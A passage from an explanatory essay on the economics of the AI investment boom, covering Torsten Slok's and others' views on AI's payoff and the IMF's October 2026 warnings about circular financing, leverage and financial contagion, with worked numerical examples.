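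He also thinks AI's effect so far has been small. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), which summarizes a discussion with him in September, puts AI's net contribution to GDP growth at about 0.1 percentage points. It also says that long-term returns for investors probably depend on widespread adoption by businesses, which is close to Slok's premise. Hatzius doesn't expect mass unemployment, and his best guess is that the unemployment rate in ten years won't be very different from today's 4.1 percent.

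His optimism about the economy gives only limited support to the share prices of AI companies. If AI's contribution to annual growth rises steadily from 0.1 percentage points in 2027 to 0.4 in 2034, as he predicted in 2023, the American economy will then be about 2 percent larger than it would have been without AI. At the economy's present size, that is roughly $620 billion a year. This would be a large gain for the country, but it would come years after Gartner's deadline and is less than half of the $1.4 trillion a year that data center owners need worldwide. AI companies would also have to share it with their customers and with workers. The forecast is three years old and models have improved greatly since, so the true gain may be much larger. Even so, "economywide profits" can rise without the companies that paid for the data centers getting an adequate share.

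### Slok's more hopeful remarks in November

A month after the October note, Slok discussed AI on the podcast of Laurence Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University. In his summary of the episode, *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, Kotlikoff describes Slok as cautiously optimistic and much more hopeful than Kotlikoff himself. Slok still saw no sign of AI in national labor productivity or in employment, and he said AI would have to bring major productivity gains to justify even the money already spent.

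So the change from October is mainly one of tone. "Zero financial payoff" describes the past, and Slok can be cautiously hopeful about the future while still thinking there has been no payoff yet. Still, the new tone counts against headlines that presented him as having dismissed AI.

According to Kotlikoff's summary, AI is on course to make up more than half of American net domestic investment by 2028 and two-thirds by 2030. Net investment is total investment minus the wear on existing buildings and machines, so it measures how much the country adds to its productive capital. Kotlikoff calls AI essentially the only thing driving American growth in recent years, which is hard to reconcile with Hatzius's 0.1 points. Much of the difference probably comes from imports. When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, investment rises but GDP doesn't, because statisticians subtract the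 import.

The two men also discussed the possibility that AI raises productivity dramatically without earning enough to repay its investors. Kotlikoff writes that shareholders would then do badly while the country did well, unless the fall in share prices caused a recession. Jared Bernstein, who was President Biden's chief economic adviser, similarly thinks AI is likely to improve productivity significantly but calls it "probably a bubble" in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026), a conversation recorded on November 12.

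## The IMF's warning about AI and financial stability

On October 13, eleven days before Slok's note, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) that a fall in AI-related share and bond prices could cause wider financial turmoil. The warning is independent of Slok's claim.

Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, summarize the report's three main risks: an AI-driven market correction, a sharper rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. They credit the companies driving the boom with exceptional earnings growth and call AI an important support for the world economy; they don't say that it has failed to pay off. They worry that investment and profits might falter while investors are counting on more of both.

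AI also contributes to the other two risks. Hyperscalers now sell enough bonds to compete with governments for investors' money, and advanced AI models can speed up both cyberattacks and defenses. In more than 70 percent of cases reported this year, attackers exploited a software flaw so quickly that the software's maker had almost no time to fix it. That danger would exist even if AI were highly profitable for every company in the S&P 493.

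Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, compared the AI boom with the internet bubble in an interview published the day before Slok's note (葛, 2026, *专访IMF全球市场分析部助理主管*). He considers the present situation better because many AI companies earn substantial profits, whereas hardly any internet company made real money. This is only partly reassuring, since Cisco, Intel and Microsoft were very profitable in 2000, and Cisco's shares still lost more than 80 percent of their value by late 2002. Wu also limits his favorable view of AI profits to the makers of chips and hardware. He says OpenAI and Anthropic are burning large amounts of cash, and he isn't sure that the hyperscalers' gains will last.

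### How circular financing works

Much of the IMF's concern is about circular financing, in which an AI supplier funds a customer that commits to buy from the supplier or its partners. For example, a chipmaker with plenty of cash might fund a young AI company that can't afford its chips, and the company would commit to buying them.

- The chipmaker buys $3 billion of shares in the AI company.
- A bank lends the AI company $6.5 billion.
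- The AI company promises to buy $14 billion of chips over the next several years.

The chipmaker and the bank have funded the first $9.5 billion of purchases. The AI company has to get the other $4.5 billion, plus money for salaries, electricity and interest, from its customers or new investors.

This arrangement is not improper in itself. Carmakers also lend people the money to buy their cars. If the AI company finds enough paying customers, everyone in the example does well. But the chipmaker's sales look like independent demand even though it supplied some of the money. In the late 1990s, the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to startups that bought from them, and lost a great deal when those startups failed.

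The amounts in the example are one-hundredth of the IMF's totals. The IMF reviewed 14 such deals since 2023, in which investors provided about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that hyperscalers led the investors and that the money went to financially weaker AI companies. The $650 billion of debt is the most important new number in the review because press coverage had mostly dealt with the equity and the purchase promises.

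The companies that received the investment owe only about $320 billion of that debt. Adding the $300 billion of equity gives them $620 billion toward the $1.4 trillion of purchases they have promised, so they still need $780 billion. Even if they could use all of the debt, they would be $450 billion short. Over seven years, $780 billion is about $110 billion a year. The leading AI developers are growing fast enough that earning that much isn't absurd, but they can do it only if their customers keep buying more.

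The IMF's $1.4 trillion probably overlaps with the $1.7 trillion of signed contracts that Citi counted, so adding the two would count many contracts twice.

### The "triple whammy"

Suppose that after two years the AI company has bought $4 billion of chips, but its own sales are disappointing, so it cuts its remaining orders from $10 billion to $5 billion.

- The chipmaker loses $5 billion of revenue that it was expecting.
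- Its shares in the AI company, which cost $3 billion, might now be worth $1 billion.
- Investors would pay perhaps 70 cents on the dollar for the AI company's debt, so the bank's $6.5 billion loan has lost about $2 billion of its value.

Wu called this combination a "triple whammy". The IMF calls it "wrong-way risk" in its report, which Stan quotes, meaning that the investments lose value just when the sales tied to them disappear. A supplier with no stake in its customer would have lost only the sales.

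In the example, the bank takes the third loss. The chipmaker could suffer from it too if it had guaranteed the loan or had itself borrowed in expectation of the $14 billion order. Something like this may be common, since about $330 billion of the debt in the 14 deals is outside the companies that received the investment.

A handful of companies account for most of the financing and purchase promises, so the deals are much riskier together than 14 independent deals would be. If seven of the deals depended on the same AI developer, one bad year at that developer would damage all seven.

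### How losses could spread

A fall in AI asset prices could spread to world markets through the financing links between companies and through investors' holdings, according to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026). The size of the damage would depend heavily on who had borrowed.

凤凰网's *IMF发出最严重警告* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' share of the world's new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose from less than 1 percent in 2024 to 10 percent. Their share of all outstanding investment-grade bonds is much smaller, because most of those bonds are several years old. Even if hyperscalers can repay their debts from their other businesses, their bondholders could lose money in the meantime. If investors demand a yield of 6.5 percent instead of 5.5 percent, the price of a new 30-year bond drops by about 13 percent.

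The pace of borrowing is already a problem for some buyers. Baird-Remba (2026), in *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite*, reports that credit strategists find AI companies' bond sales hard to predict and a strain on investors' portfolios. The IMF worries more about neoclouds than about hyperscalers because neoclouds have more debt and lower profits.

**Investors who borrowed to buy shares can be forced to sell when prices fall.** Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $200 million to buy $300 million of AI shares. The shares fall 20 percent, to $240 million. The fund still owes $200 million, so only $40 million of its own money is left, and it holds six times that amount in shares. If its lender allows no more than three times, the fund has to sell half its shares, leaving $120 million. The sale pushes prices down further and may force other funds to sell.

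According to Stan, hedge funds' gross share positions and investors' margin loans, which are used to buy shares, have grown since 2024 and now equal about 15 percent of the advanced economies' GDP. Much of this is unrelated to AI. The gross positions include bets on falling prices, which would gain in a crash, so the figure overstates how much these investors would lose.

Wu also worries about leveraged funds that track one company's stock. A fund that promises twice the stock's daily return might have $100 million from investors and hold $200 million of exposure. If the stock drops 10 percent, the investors have $80 million left and the exposure falls to $180 million. The fund must cut that to $160 million, twice what investors have left, so it sells $20 million of exposure while the price is already falling. Wu told 葛 that such funds are still small worldwide but are growing very quickly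 and are popular in parts of Asia. South Korea's stock market, where a few AI-related companies drive the index, could be especially vulnerable.

**Private credit funds** collect money from investors and lend it to companies. Many also offer credit lines, which promise borrowers more money on request. A fund with $1 billion in cash and $3 billion in promised credit lines runs short if borrowers use more than a third of those lines. It then has to borrow, sell rarely traded loans, or turn borrowers away. A furniture maker with no connection to AI could lose its credit because its lender had also financed data centers.

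The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*, from April, lists Slok's employer, Apollo, among five firms that had limited how much money investors could withdraw from private credit funds. Such limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans quickly, but investors who need cash must then sell something else.

**Insurers and pension funds.** A life insurer pays its customers over decades, so it can usually wait out a fall in prices. Vamvakidis and Wu describe two developments that make waiting harder. Insurers and pension funds use more derivatives, contracts that can oblige them to hand over cash within a day when markets move. They have also bought more assets that are hard to sell, and they rely on the same asset managers. If several insurers need cash in the same week, one manager may be selling the same assets for all of them.

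American banks increased their loans to hedge funds, private credit funds and other nonbank lenders by 18 percent this year, and their exposures to private equity and private credit by 30 percent. These figures come from the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the report at length. The IMF itself thinks these exposures "do not appear to pose systemic risks on their own" but could bring meaningful losses under severe stress. A bank with no loans to AI companies can still lose money on AI through a fund that lent to them.

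### What the bank stress test assumes

In the IMF's latest stress test, a calculation of how banks would cope with a severe shock, the world's banks hold up well as a group. But banks with 22 percent of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18 percent a year ago.

The scenario is much harsher than a fall in AI shares alone. It combines an AI-led correction with a further rise in bond yields, according to the World Socialist Web Site. 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), an automated summary, also includes an energy-price shock and higher inflation. Higher yields lower the value of the government bonds that banks hold, and expensive energy makes it harder for many borrowers to repay. An AI crash alone would presumably leave far fewer banks short of capital, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 22 percent to AI.

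A bank can also fall below the limit without going bankrupt. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and regulators require capital of at least 8 percent of assets. If the bank loses $3 billion, it has $97 billion of assets and $7 billion of capital, or 7.2 percent. It can still pay everyone it owes. But if it can't raise new capital, it has to cut about a tenth of its loans and investments, down to $87.5 billion of assets, to get back to 8 percent. When banks with a fifth of the world's banking assets do this at the same time, ordinary companies find it hard to borrow.

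The rise from 18 to 22 percent could mean that banks have become weaker or that the scenario was tougher.

### From "modest" to a main risk

In April, the IMF was less worried about AI. It thought a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment significantly and hurt companies that relied on circular financing, but said the impact on financial stability "appears modest currently".

Some of the change since then comes from what the IMF thinks could cause trouble. In April, it was the war, which could hurt AI companies among others. In October, the fund also considered that trouble could start within the AI industry, if investment and profits didn't last.

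The IMF also knew more about the debt than it had in April, when it mentioned circular financing, because the review of 14 deals had quantified the borrowing behind it. Hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investment, was falling fast, so they needed to borrow more. Higher bond yields also made new debt more expensive.

The IMF's April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* has a box on hyperscalers' balance sheets and the obsolescence of their equipment. The two are connected because a company's debt can outlast the equipment it paid for. For example, suppose a company borrows $10 billion for ten years to buy chips that are useful for five, and repays $1 billion a year. After five years it still owes $5 billion on chips that are worth almost nothing, and it needs another $10 billion for new ones. A company that borrows to build an office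 tower doesn't have this problem, because the tower is still there when the loan ends.

The two reports differ less than the words "modest" and "main risk" suggest. The IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) records officials at the April briefing describing markets as resilient and banks as well capitalized, and the fund said much the same in October. 耿 and 刘 (2026) report in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* that the IMF thinks the three risks it warned about in October would threaten the financial system only if existing weaknesses, such as too much borrowing, amplified them.

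Wu makes the same distinction when he says that an AI correction might be just a market event. The recent fall in AI stocks is a partial test of that distinction. The Atlantic Council's *Are rising bond yields and elevated leverage a recipe for market turmoil?* (2026) described a correction in AI stocks as already under way in August. On October 22 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 6.7 percent, to more than 26 percent below its June high. Many investors lost money, but Wu still described trading in the main government bond markets as orderly.

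This partly supports him, but chipmakers are the most profitable part of the industry, and a fall in their share prices doesn't stop them from paying their debts. The IMF is more worried about companies that would need new money to survive, and a drop in chip stocks is weak evidence of what would happen if one of those companies defaulted.

### What an AI downturn could do to the economy

The IMF also warns that an AI crash could reduce global GDP, investment and consumption by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*.

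Gartner forecasts AI capital spending averaging $1.25 trillion a year through 2030. If a third of one year's spending disappeared, the loss would be about $420 billion, or 0.35 percent of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* forecasts global growth of 3.1 percent this year, so by this rough estimate the lost investment alone would cause a noticeable slowdown, but not a global recession.

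Slower growth in consumer spending would make it worse. Goldman Sachs thinks the rise in AI-related shares added 0.4 points to the growth of American consumer spending, and that boost would disappear if the shares merely stopped rising. Consumers account for about two-thirds of American GDP, so GDP growth would lose almost 0.3 points, and more if the shares fell. Neither calculation includes a credit squeeze like the one in the stress test, which could easily do more damage than both.

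The timing would also be bad. In August, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, described a "tug of war" between the energy shock from the Middle East and the extra demand from AI, according to The Star's *IMF chief urges action on rising fiscal risks* (2026). Without that demand, little would offset the shock, and governments with high debts would have less room to help than in earlier downturns.

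### Limits on borrowing, and objections to them

Wu would rather strengthen the financial system now than clean up after a crash. The IMF therefore wants governments to limit borrowing in AI, private credit and other nonbank finance. It also wants limits on liquidity mismatches, which arise when a fund promises investors quick access to money it has lent out for years. Two of the IMF's proposals apply to banks.

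One is a sectoral capital requirement, which makes banks fund more of each loan to a risky sector with shareholders' money. Suppose a bank funds a $100 million loan to an AI company with $8 million of capital and $92 million of deposits, and regulators raise the required capital to $12 million. If shareholders expect 10 percent a year and deposits cost 4 percent, the change adds $240,000 a year, or 0.24 percentage points, to the cost of the loan. That wouldn't deter many borrowers in a boom. The main benefit is that the capital behind the loan could absorb a loss of $12 million instead of $8 million.

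The other is a concentration requirement, which limits how much a bank can have at stake in one sector. If the limit were 50 percent of capital, a bank with $10 billion of capital could lend AI companies at most $5 billion in total. Regulators already limit loans to a single borrower, but a bank can follow that rule and still lend to ten neoclouds that all depend on the same few customers.

There are reasonable objections to both.

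- Lending may simply move. If banks have to charge more or stop at a limit, private credit funds can take over the business, and firms like Apollo would gain. The IMF partly anticipates this, since its proposal also covers banks' exposures to private credit. But it doesn't reach a fund that gets all of its money from pension savers.
- "AI" is hard to define as a sector. A loan to Microsoft and a loan to a neocloud with one big customer carry very different risks, and a rule that treats them alike would overcharge the first and undercharge the second.
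- Hyperscalers borrow largely by selling bonds, many of which insurers and pension funds buy. Rules for banks do little about that.
- The limits could arrive too late. If regulators tighten them while AI prices are falling, they may cut off credit to companies that would otherwise have survived.
- If AI eventually raises productivity as much as Hatzius expects, restricting credit now delays something useful.

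The first and third objections seem the most serious to me, because the riskiest borrowing may already be outside the banks. Both are reasons to also collect better data on nonbank lenders and supervise them more closely, as the IMF recommended in April. The last objection is weaker than it looks, because profitable companies can still pay for data centers from their earnings or by selling shares, and an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest shouldn't stop a good project.

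### The one link to Slok

Slok asked whether AI's customers had gained financially, while the IMF asked what would happen to lenders and investors if AI asset prices fell. Disappointing returns for customers could start such a fall. If the S&P 493 got little from AI and spent less on it, AI developers would struggle to make the purchases they had promised, and the triple whammy would follow. Slok's "painful repricing" of AI stocks would then become a problem for lenders as well as shareholders.

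Wu said in his interview that people widely hope AI will raise productivity and eventually profits, but that solid evidence for this is still lacking. His view is closer to the "no signs" in Slok's title than to Slok's "zero". Wu would be very worried if AI investment kept relying mainly on growing debt while it remained unclear how that investment would make a profit.

A correction could also start without bad news about customers. Wu pointed to government bond yields when asked which of the three risks was most likely to set off the next crisis. Yields have risen since the war in the Middle East began, and he attributes more than half of the rise to energy prices and much of the rest to doubts about public finances. *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks* (Randall, 2026) lists competition from AI companies for capital as another pressure on bond markets. Marc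 Seidner of the bond manager PIMCO agrees that these companies now compete with governments for investors' money, but he doesn't consider this the main reason for higher yields.

Markets fell sharply in early November. *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt* (Ma, 2026) quotes an economist who blamed the higher yields on "mounting fiscal stress", not AI. Later that month, *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks* (Jeffery, 2026) reported that Adrian saw AI as one of several threats, along with government debt, leverage and geopolitics.

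Higher yields could hurt the AI company in the example even if its customers were happy. Suppose it has to refinance its $6.5 billion loan, and the interest rate has risen from 7 to 10 percent. It now pays $195 million more a year in interest. If it saves that money by ordering fewer chips, the chipmaker loses sales even though demand for AI has not weakened.
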